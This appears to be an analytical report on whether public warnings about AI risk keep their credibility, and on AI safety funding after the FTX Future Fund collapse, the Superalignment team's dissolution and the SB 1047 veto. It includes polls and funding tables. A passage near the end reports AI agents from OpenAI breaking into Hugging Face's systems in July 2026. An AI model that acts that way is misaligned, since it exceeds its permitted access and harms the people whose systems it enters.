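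Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, objected to journalists' deference. He found it odd that a junior researcher's resignation had set off a panic over claims others had made for years. He thought the industry had trained the public to believe that only its geniuses could understand or judge the technology. This is a good reason to question insiders more closely, but it does less to explain why people outside the companies are concerned. Hinton, for example, who had left Google in 2023, called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable".

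Some critics believe that AI companies warn of danger to advertise their products' power or to distract people from present harms. Others suspect that the companies want governments to ban smaller competitors. Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues more carefully that a warning can be true and still work as advertising, "intentional or not", because a technology that could end civilisation also sounds capable of handling office email.

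Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies to the versions of the accusation that involve a deliberate scheme. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. He also shows that Amodei was debating the danger in October 2013, when Amodei had no job in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. He points as well to people who gave up money to speak. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon surrendered his Anthropic shares when he left.

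This is strong evidence that many people who warn about AI are sincere, but Serazio's argument doesn't depend on their being insincere. A company that believed in the danger from the start may also have since learned that talking about it brings in customers. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* notes that Anthropic was preparing for a possible stock-market listing while calling for a worldwide mechanism to slow AI development.

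Nobody has shown that the warnings raise more money than they cost. Marcus claims that investors add billions whenever someone predicts doom, but investors also had good reason to invest in a company whose model could find thousands of software flaws. A fair test would compare companies that released similar models with and without a warning. Warnings can also invite regulation, and in June 2026 Anthropic temporarily lost the right to offer its best products. Coxon himself said that executives understate their fears in public to sound sensible, the opposite of what an advertiser would do.

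Coxon's critics also questioned who was behind him. Marcus describes a hostile thread that cast Coxon as a Democratic operative "without real evidence", and false statements about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic. Such attacks are one thing AI researchers fear when they consider giving a warning. The audience figures cannot show whether anyone organised the sharing of the posts. Television interviews and replies from well-known researchers would have spread them widely anyway, and Hubinger's reply alone had 37 million views.

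### Public concern and government action

Americans were more concerned about AI in 2025 than in 2021. If earlier warnings had exhausted their patience, concern should have fallen as the years passed without a catastrophe. The Pew Research Center has regularly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2025. In October 2026, an AP-NORC poll found that most adults thought AI was developing too fast.

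The jump came in the year of the pause letter and the extinction statement, but that was also ChatGPT's first full year, so the polls cannot show how much the warnings contributed. The later figures are more useful because they show that concern stayed almost unchanged over two years in which AI did not cause a catastrophe. But the question about daily life combines worries about AI's effects on things like jobs, fraud and children's schoolwork, so belief in extinction warnings could have fallen while other worries grew.

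Coxon's audience of millions is also evidence against warning fatigue, since his message was an old one. Ball suggests that the posts were a final straw for people already uneasy about how fast AI was changing their lives. If so, direct experience of the technology had made the warning more believable, much as living through a tornado outbreak may make people take the next siren seriously. But people can view a post without agreeing with it, and some presumably read Coxon's posts to mock them.

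The US government's response was inconsistent. On 14 September, six days after Coxon's posts, President Donald Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. VandeHei and Allen write that in November its members were scrambling to understand the growing risk of cyberattacks and assessing reports of possible breaches almost daily. Early that month Trump said he did not mind "guardrails", but on 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

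Officials seem to respond most readily to dangers they can already see. The task force worked on software flaws and failing networks, for which it had test results and incident reports. Nobody could supply similar evidence for extinction. A government can take warnings about software flaws seriously while dismissing warnings about extinction, even when both come from the same company, so it is difficult to tell from policy alone whether Anthropic or anyone else giving warnings has gained or lost credibility.

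No series of polls seems to track trust in the people who warn about AI. Some pollsters ask whether people trust businesses to use AI responsibly, but trust in the warners needs to be measured separately, because a person who distrusts Anthropic's motives may still believe Hubinger's estimate, or the reverse. Pollsters could measure it better by asking the same people, before and after an event such as the release of Fable 5, how far they believe particular warners and how much they worry about AI. They could also tell half of the respondents about GPT-2 first. If Marcus's comparison makes later warnings less credible, that half should be less willing to believe them.

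## Failed AI safety initiatives and the funding that followed

Grants are easier to track than trust, although donors give for many reasons. Three prominent efforts to make AI safer failed between November 2022 and September 2024. The FTX Future Fund, a large new donor, collapsed with the cryptocurrency exchange that funded it. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team less than a year after promising it a large share of the company's computing power. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models.

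Funding then grew several times over. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organisation committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the field's largest funder. It mainly directs the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

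This growth rules out a general collapse of support. It is weaker evidence that the failures did no harm, because donors' growing wealth and the rapid progress of AI could have increased funding anyway.

### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, supported effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how money and careers can do the most good. His Future Fund began making grants in February 2022 for work on AI, pandemics and other global dangers. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that it gave about $32 million to AI safety projects by August. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November after a huge fraud, and many recipients of grants from the previous three months had to return the money.

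The larger loss was expected future funding. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024), Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes that Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to eventually grant tens of billions of dollars, and that the fund's collapse more than halved Open Philanthropy's estimate of future funding for work on global catastrophic risks.

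Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments to AI safety, biosecurity and effective altruism that November and gave two main reasons. The Future Fund's grantees would now be competing for Open Philanthropy's money, and its own assets had shrunk, partly because Meta's shares had fallen. Neither reason implies that it had lost confidence in AI safety.

The pause was brief, but the standard for new grants rose. Staff ranked nearly all the grants from the previous 18 months and decided how far down the list they could afford to go. Open Philanthropy estimated in *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* that about 55% of its recent spending in these areas would have met the new standard. It still expected total funding to stay level or rise, because so many good projects now had no other donor.

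Berger explains why one donor's collapse can lead another to give more. If the good a field does grows with the logarithm of its total funding, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to that total, so halving the funding doubles the value of the next dollar. Partly for this reason, Open Philanthropy decided to try to double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years. The argument works only if the remaining donor still trusts the projects that lost their funding.

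It is unclear how much of the lost money other donors replaced. Open Philanthropy invited the Future Fund's grantees to apply to it, but judged their applications by its usual standards and did not guarantee funding. It gave $753,162 to help individuals change careers, and listed its grants to affected organisations separately. Some smaller donors were still short of money a year later. According to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individual researchers and small projects, reported in September 2023 that the fund needed another $450,000 a month.

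The collapse of FTX also damaged trust within effective altruism. The research group Rethink Priorities surveyed members in December 2022 and found that their satisfaction with the community had fallen by half a point to one point on a ten-point scale. Nearly a third said they had lost substantial trust in its leaders or public figures. The survey may understate the damage, because people who had already left in disgust were less likely to answer. It also measured trust in the movement, not belief that AI is dangerous.

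A grant for a conference venue caused further embarrassment. Open Philanthropy had helped to buy Wytham Abbey, near Oxford, when FTX's promises made money seem plentiful. Berger regretted not objecting to a purchase that critics could mock as an "effective altruist castle". He believed it had harmed the reputations of many uninvolved people and organisations. This is spillover, although Berger did not measure its size.

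In the same review, Berger wrote that he wanted Open Philanthropy to be a little more independent of effective altruism as a community and brand. His organisation kept funding AI safety while it tried to distance itself from the movement. This suggests that, at least with this donor, the scandal hurt the effective altruism label more than the case for AI safety. In August 2026, Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) described the movement as once "nearly discredited" and now about to receive tens of billions of dollars.

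### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team, and the company promised it 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI system about as capable as a human alignment researcher and use it to do much of the remaining research. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals people intend.

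The 20% promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If the company's computing power later tripled, the same amount would be less than 7% of the total. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and had never provided the promised share.

Sutskever and Leike resigned that month. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

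Leike had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders but still believed in the research, and he joined Anthropic within weeks to continue it. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $1 billion by September 2024. Its investors were buying a share of a business with a famous scientist, so the investment is weak evidence of their interest in safety. Still, the team's leaders were able to find work and funding after the failure.

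The idea of using AI to speed up alignment research also survived. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving awarded its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, to Resolution, a nonprofit led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reports that the nonprofit had been set up only the month before. Resolution aims to have AI systems do part of the theoretical work needed to establish whether a model is safe. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is a base grant and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the group needs.

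Resolution is less likely to have one of Superalignment's problems, because its money comes from an outside donor and no product team can take its computing budget. But Coefficient Giving is its only initial funder, so it still depends on one organisation's goodwill. There is little sign that Superalignment's failure led to the grant. Resolution's stated reasons are that AI can now make real progress on theory and that nonprofits finally have a chance to narrow the resource gap with the leading companies.

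In August 2024, after a group of senators asked about the original promise, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. This was a different promise, and it is hard to judge because "safety efforts" could include routine product work that OpenAI would have done anyway, and because outsiders had no way to measure those efforts.

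A pledge of money to outsiders is easier to check because the recipients can confirm it. OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for alignment research in December 2023, and *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* counts $9.9 million from that programme in 2024. So the same company, and largely the same team, appear to have kept this promise.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the next test of how a failed safety effort affects later funding. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest compiled in mid-2026, lists no AI safety grants from the foundation in 2025 and estimates that it will give $250 million in 2026.

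### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether people were using a model for anything risky.

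Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. The table compares the main provisions.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, at a cost above $100 million | Trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations; most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Developers must write one, follow it and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Developers must publish one and follow it |
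| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down completely | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Largest penalties | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation |
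| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

SB 53 keeps a threshold based on model size, the feature Newsom had criticised most prominently. The main provisions it drops are the shutdown requirement, the audits and the heavy penalties. This suggests that the cost to companies affected the outcome more than the governor's stated objection did.

The veto of SB 1047 shaped the new bill, SB 53. When he issued the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise the state on regulating advanced AI, and they reported in June 2025. SB 53 had begun that year as a narrower bill on whistleblowers and public computing resources. In July Wiener's office announced that he was expanding it based on the group's recommendations, and Newsom credited their report when he signed the bill.

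This is good evidence that a failure can help the next effort, because the people involved recorded the connection at the time. But Wiener may have learned what the governor would sign rather than what would prevent a disaster. SB 53 lets the public see companies' safety promises and penalises companies for breaking them, but it does much less than SB 1047 would have done to make those promises demanding.

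The first bill also created opposition that outlasted it. Berger (2025) reports in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that governments were less interested in AI safety policy in 2024 than in 2023, and that an organised lobby against regulation had emerged. Berger thought the original version of SB 1047 had mobilised at least some thoughtful and influential opponents. That version would have created a new state agency and exposed developers to perjury charges for false statements about safety. Wiener removed both provisions in August 2024, but by then opponents had spent months campaigning against the bill.

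Berger was unsure how much of the opposition the advocates could have avoided. Companies had more money at stake every year, and AI had caused no large public disaster, so resistance would probably have grown anyway. The lobby's existence therefore doesn't show how much damage SB 1047 did.

Opponents of regulation soon had a political committee as well. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) says that by mid-October 2026 the committee had spent $28.4 million and reported no new donations in the latest quarter, and Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million contribution after OpenAI's staff protested. The committee had spent $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, a congressional candidate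 in New York. Bores lost, but the winner later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

Committees that favour AI safety were raising money at the same time. Guardrails Alliance reported $1.65 million in new donations, Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending, and Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave another $3 million to a group supporting Wiener's campaign for Congress. These are recent sums, not totals for the election, so they can't show which side spent more. But Wiener could still attract large donations two years after his safety bill was vetoed. Hashim and Irwin attribute the change mainly to alarming AI incidents and to voters who wanted regulation, not to anything advocates had done to repair their reputation after 2024.

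### What donors gave from 2021 to 2026

No consistent series covers all six years. Open Philanthropy's annual reviews for 2021 and 2022 give only combined totals for all its causes, including global health and farm animal welfare. The table is in millions of dollars and combines funders' own figures with outside counts of their published grants. SFF is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors, and Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit.

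| Year | Coefficient Giving's own figure | Outside count of its AI safety grants | Some other donors to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 400, all causes | Not available | Not available |
| 2022 | Over 650, all causes | Not available | Future Fund 32 (to August) |
| 2023 | Over 750, all causes | 46 | SFF 30, Long-Term Future Fund 4 |
| 2024 | 168 | 64 | SFF 13, OpenAI 10, Long-Term Future Fund 4 |
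| 2025 | 351 | 400 | Longview 60, SFF 35, Macroscopic 30 |
| 2026 (expected) | Over 1,000 | 1,000 | Longview 350, OpenAI Foundation 250, Macroscopic 100, SFF 20 to 40 |

Funding totals depend heavily on how AI safety is defined. Coefficient Giving's figure of $168 million for 2024 includes security and efforts to bring people into the field, while the outside count for that year is $64 million. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts technical research alone at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. Comparing the outside count for 2023 with the organisation's own figure for 2024 would suggest that funding more than tripled, but most of that increase comes from the change of definition.

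The 2026 figures are also forecasts. The bulletin's estimate for Longview, for example, doubles the increase from the first half of the year. The bulletin's figures add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Critics who combine the two into a total of more than $2 billion are mixing past and projected money. They would also be counting some of it twice, because several of the funders give to one another.

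Such forecasts have been too high before. One reader of *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* projected $189 million for the whole field in 2024, including $30 million from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The later count was $111 million, including $5 million from the institute. The projection was higher partly because it included $30 million for AI companies' own research.

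Funders may take years to spend even money they have firmly committed. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI's progress. Coefficient Giving will probably spend much less than $1 billion on AI safety in 2026 itself.

### What the growth proves

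Coefficient Giving multiplied its AI safety commitments by six in two years, which it would not have done if it had stopped believing in AI safety after these failures. But its funding for other causes grew too. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026. In 2024 it directed $87 million to charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health programmes, and in July 2026 it announced $1 billion for GiveWell (*Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*).

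The GiveWell comparison exaggerates the growth, because Open Philanthropy had deliberately cut that funding from its 2022 level of $350 million. Even so, funding also rose steeply for these causes, which had no part in the failure of Superalignment or SB 1047. Much of the growth in AI safety funding therefore came from donors having more money and wanting to give it away faster.

The timing supports the same conclusion. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI grants might not increase dramatically that year, but in August alone it committed $352 million to AI safety. The three failures were still as embarrassing in August as they had been in March. Coefficient Giving said it committed the money because powerful AI might arrive sooner than expected, and because new donors might soon bring large sums that organisations needed to be ready to use.

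Berger wrote in 2025 that Open Philanthropy had been too slow to expand its support for technical AI safety research, partly because it had struggled to hire senior people to run the programme and partly because it was disappointed with the results of its earlier technical grants. This is the clearest admission from a major AI safety donor that past failure made it give less. Berger came to think that giving less was a mistake because better AI models had made experiments more useful. Funding for technical research more than tripled between 2024 and 2025.

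Spillover from the three prominent failures is harder to find, but it may have occurred among people who never became donors. For example, a billionaire who decided in 2023 to avoid anything connected with effective altruism would not appear in any list of grants. Donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz supplied only about 15% of the money that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, across all causes. Their contribution more than doubled in 2025, to over $200 million. It might have grown sooner without FTX, or the organisation might have started looking for other donors late, as its own account suggests.

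Staff shortages also limited growth. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes important gaps for which Coefficient Giving had received no good applications. A donor that cannot assess proposals fast enough will spend less than it wants to, regardless of its opinion of the field.

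AI safety also recovered under unusually favourable conditions. Public concern about AI stayed high, and better models gave researchers new things to test. In machine translation, by contrast, the main sponsors withdrew together and had a cheaper way to get what they wanted. AI safety funding is similarly concentrated, with Coefficient Giving accounting for nearly three-quarters of the 2025 grants in the bulletin. Its dominant donor happened to become more committed, so the growth in funding shows mainly that these failures did not change the minds of a few influential people.

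### If AI valuations fall

Many of the people who may fund AI safety in the next few years own shares in AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have become rich enough to be major donors. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that this projection also depended on Anthropic and OpenAI going public.

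Anthropic did so on 19 November 2026, in what the Associated Press called the biggest such sale ever. Fortune reported that the shares fell below their initial price within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it. The value of a gift promised as a fixed number of shares would have swung by almost half within a few weeks.

Stan is particularly concerned about independent scrutiny. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in two organisations to investigate, including Redwood Research, whose funders include Coefficient Giving. If donors' wealth comes from AI companies, a crash could leave fewer outsiders able to investigate them.

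A crash could also make warnings about AI less credible. Coefficient Giving cites the "unprecedented revenue growth" of leading AI companies as one reason to expect powerful AI soon. If that reasoning holds, a collapse in revenue would be evidence against the forecast. People who have heard for years that transformative AI is close would then have some reason to trust the next warning less, and the people issuing it would have less money to make their case.

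The financial half of this problem has a precedent in 2022, when Open Philanthropy's assets lost nearly half their value, mainly because Meta's shares fell, and the Future Fund collapsed. Open Philanthropy's guidance at the time assumed that investments would earn 5% a year after inflation. At that return, a donor could spend 8% of its initial capital every year for about 20 years. If its assets halved at the start and it kept spending the same amount, the money would run out in less than eight years.

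Others doubt that a crash would do so much harm. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, an essay from late 2025, predicts a crash far larger than FTX's. Its author hoped the crash would make effective altruists reconsider their belief that human-level AI is near, but did not expect funding to dry up. One respondent accepted that the community would lose some credibility, but argued that even a 10% chance of transformative AI within the decade was enough to justify its work. This can be right under the cost–loss rule, provided the work reduces the danger. Another respondent objected that some proposals, such as racing China to build advanced AI, might increase it.

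The essay also argued that AI had little practical value for businesses, a claim that the companies' growth in 2026 has made much harder to defend. But share prices can fall even while the technology keeps improving, for example if competition forces companies to cut their prices or investors decide that they paid too much for data centres. Neither would show that AI was harmless. If share prices crashed because models had stopped improving, that would be much stronger evidence against warnings of imminent danger, so the reason for a fall would matter more than its size.

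Moskovitz has some protection from a crash because he has been gradually selling Meta shares to diversify his investments, and organisations with multi-year grants would not lose all their income at once. A crash might also make hiring easier, because Coefficient Giving now competes for staff with AI companies where safety researchers can earn millions of dollars a year, much of it in shares.

The greatest danger may be to organisations that expand expecting money that never comes. Some of the Future Fund's grantees had made plans around promised grants that were lost when FTX collapsed. Coefficient Giving now wants its grantees to grow before the expected donations arrive, because hiring takes time, although it admits that nobody knows how much will come or when. It has also begun making larger grants with fewer approvals. A $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set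 up an institute took 12 days from the first conversation. Berger had criticised the "rashness and profligacy" of some spending in the FTX era, and a prominent failure among the new grants would invite the same criticism. Paying grantees in advance protects the money they have already received, but the more they grow, the more funding they will need when those grants end.
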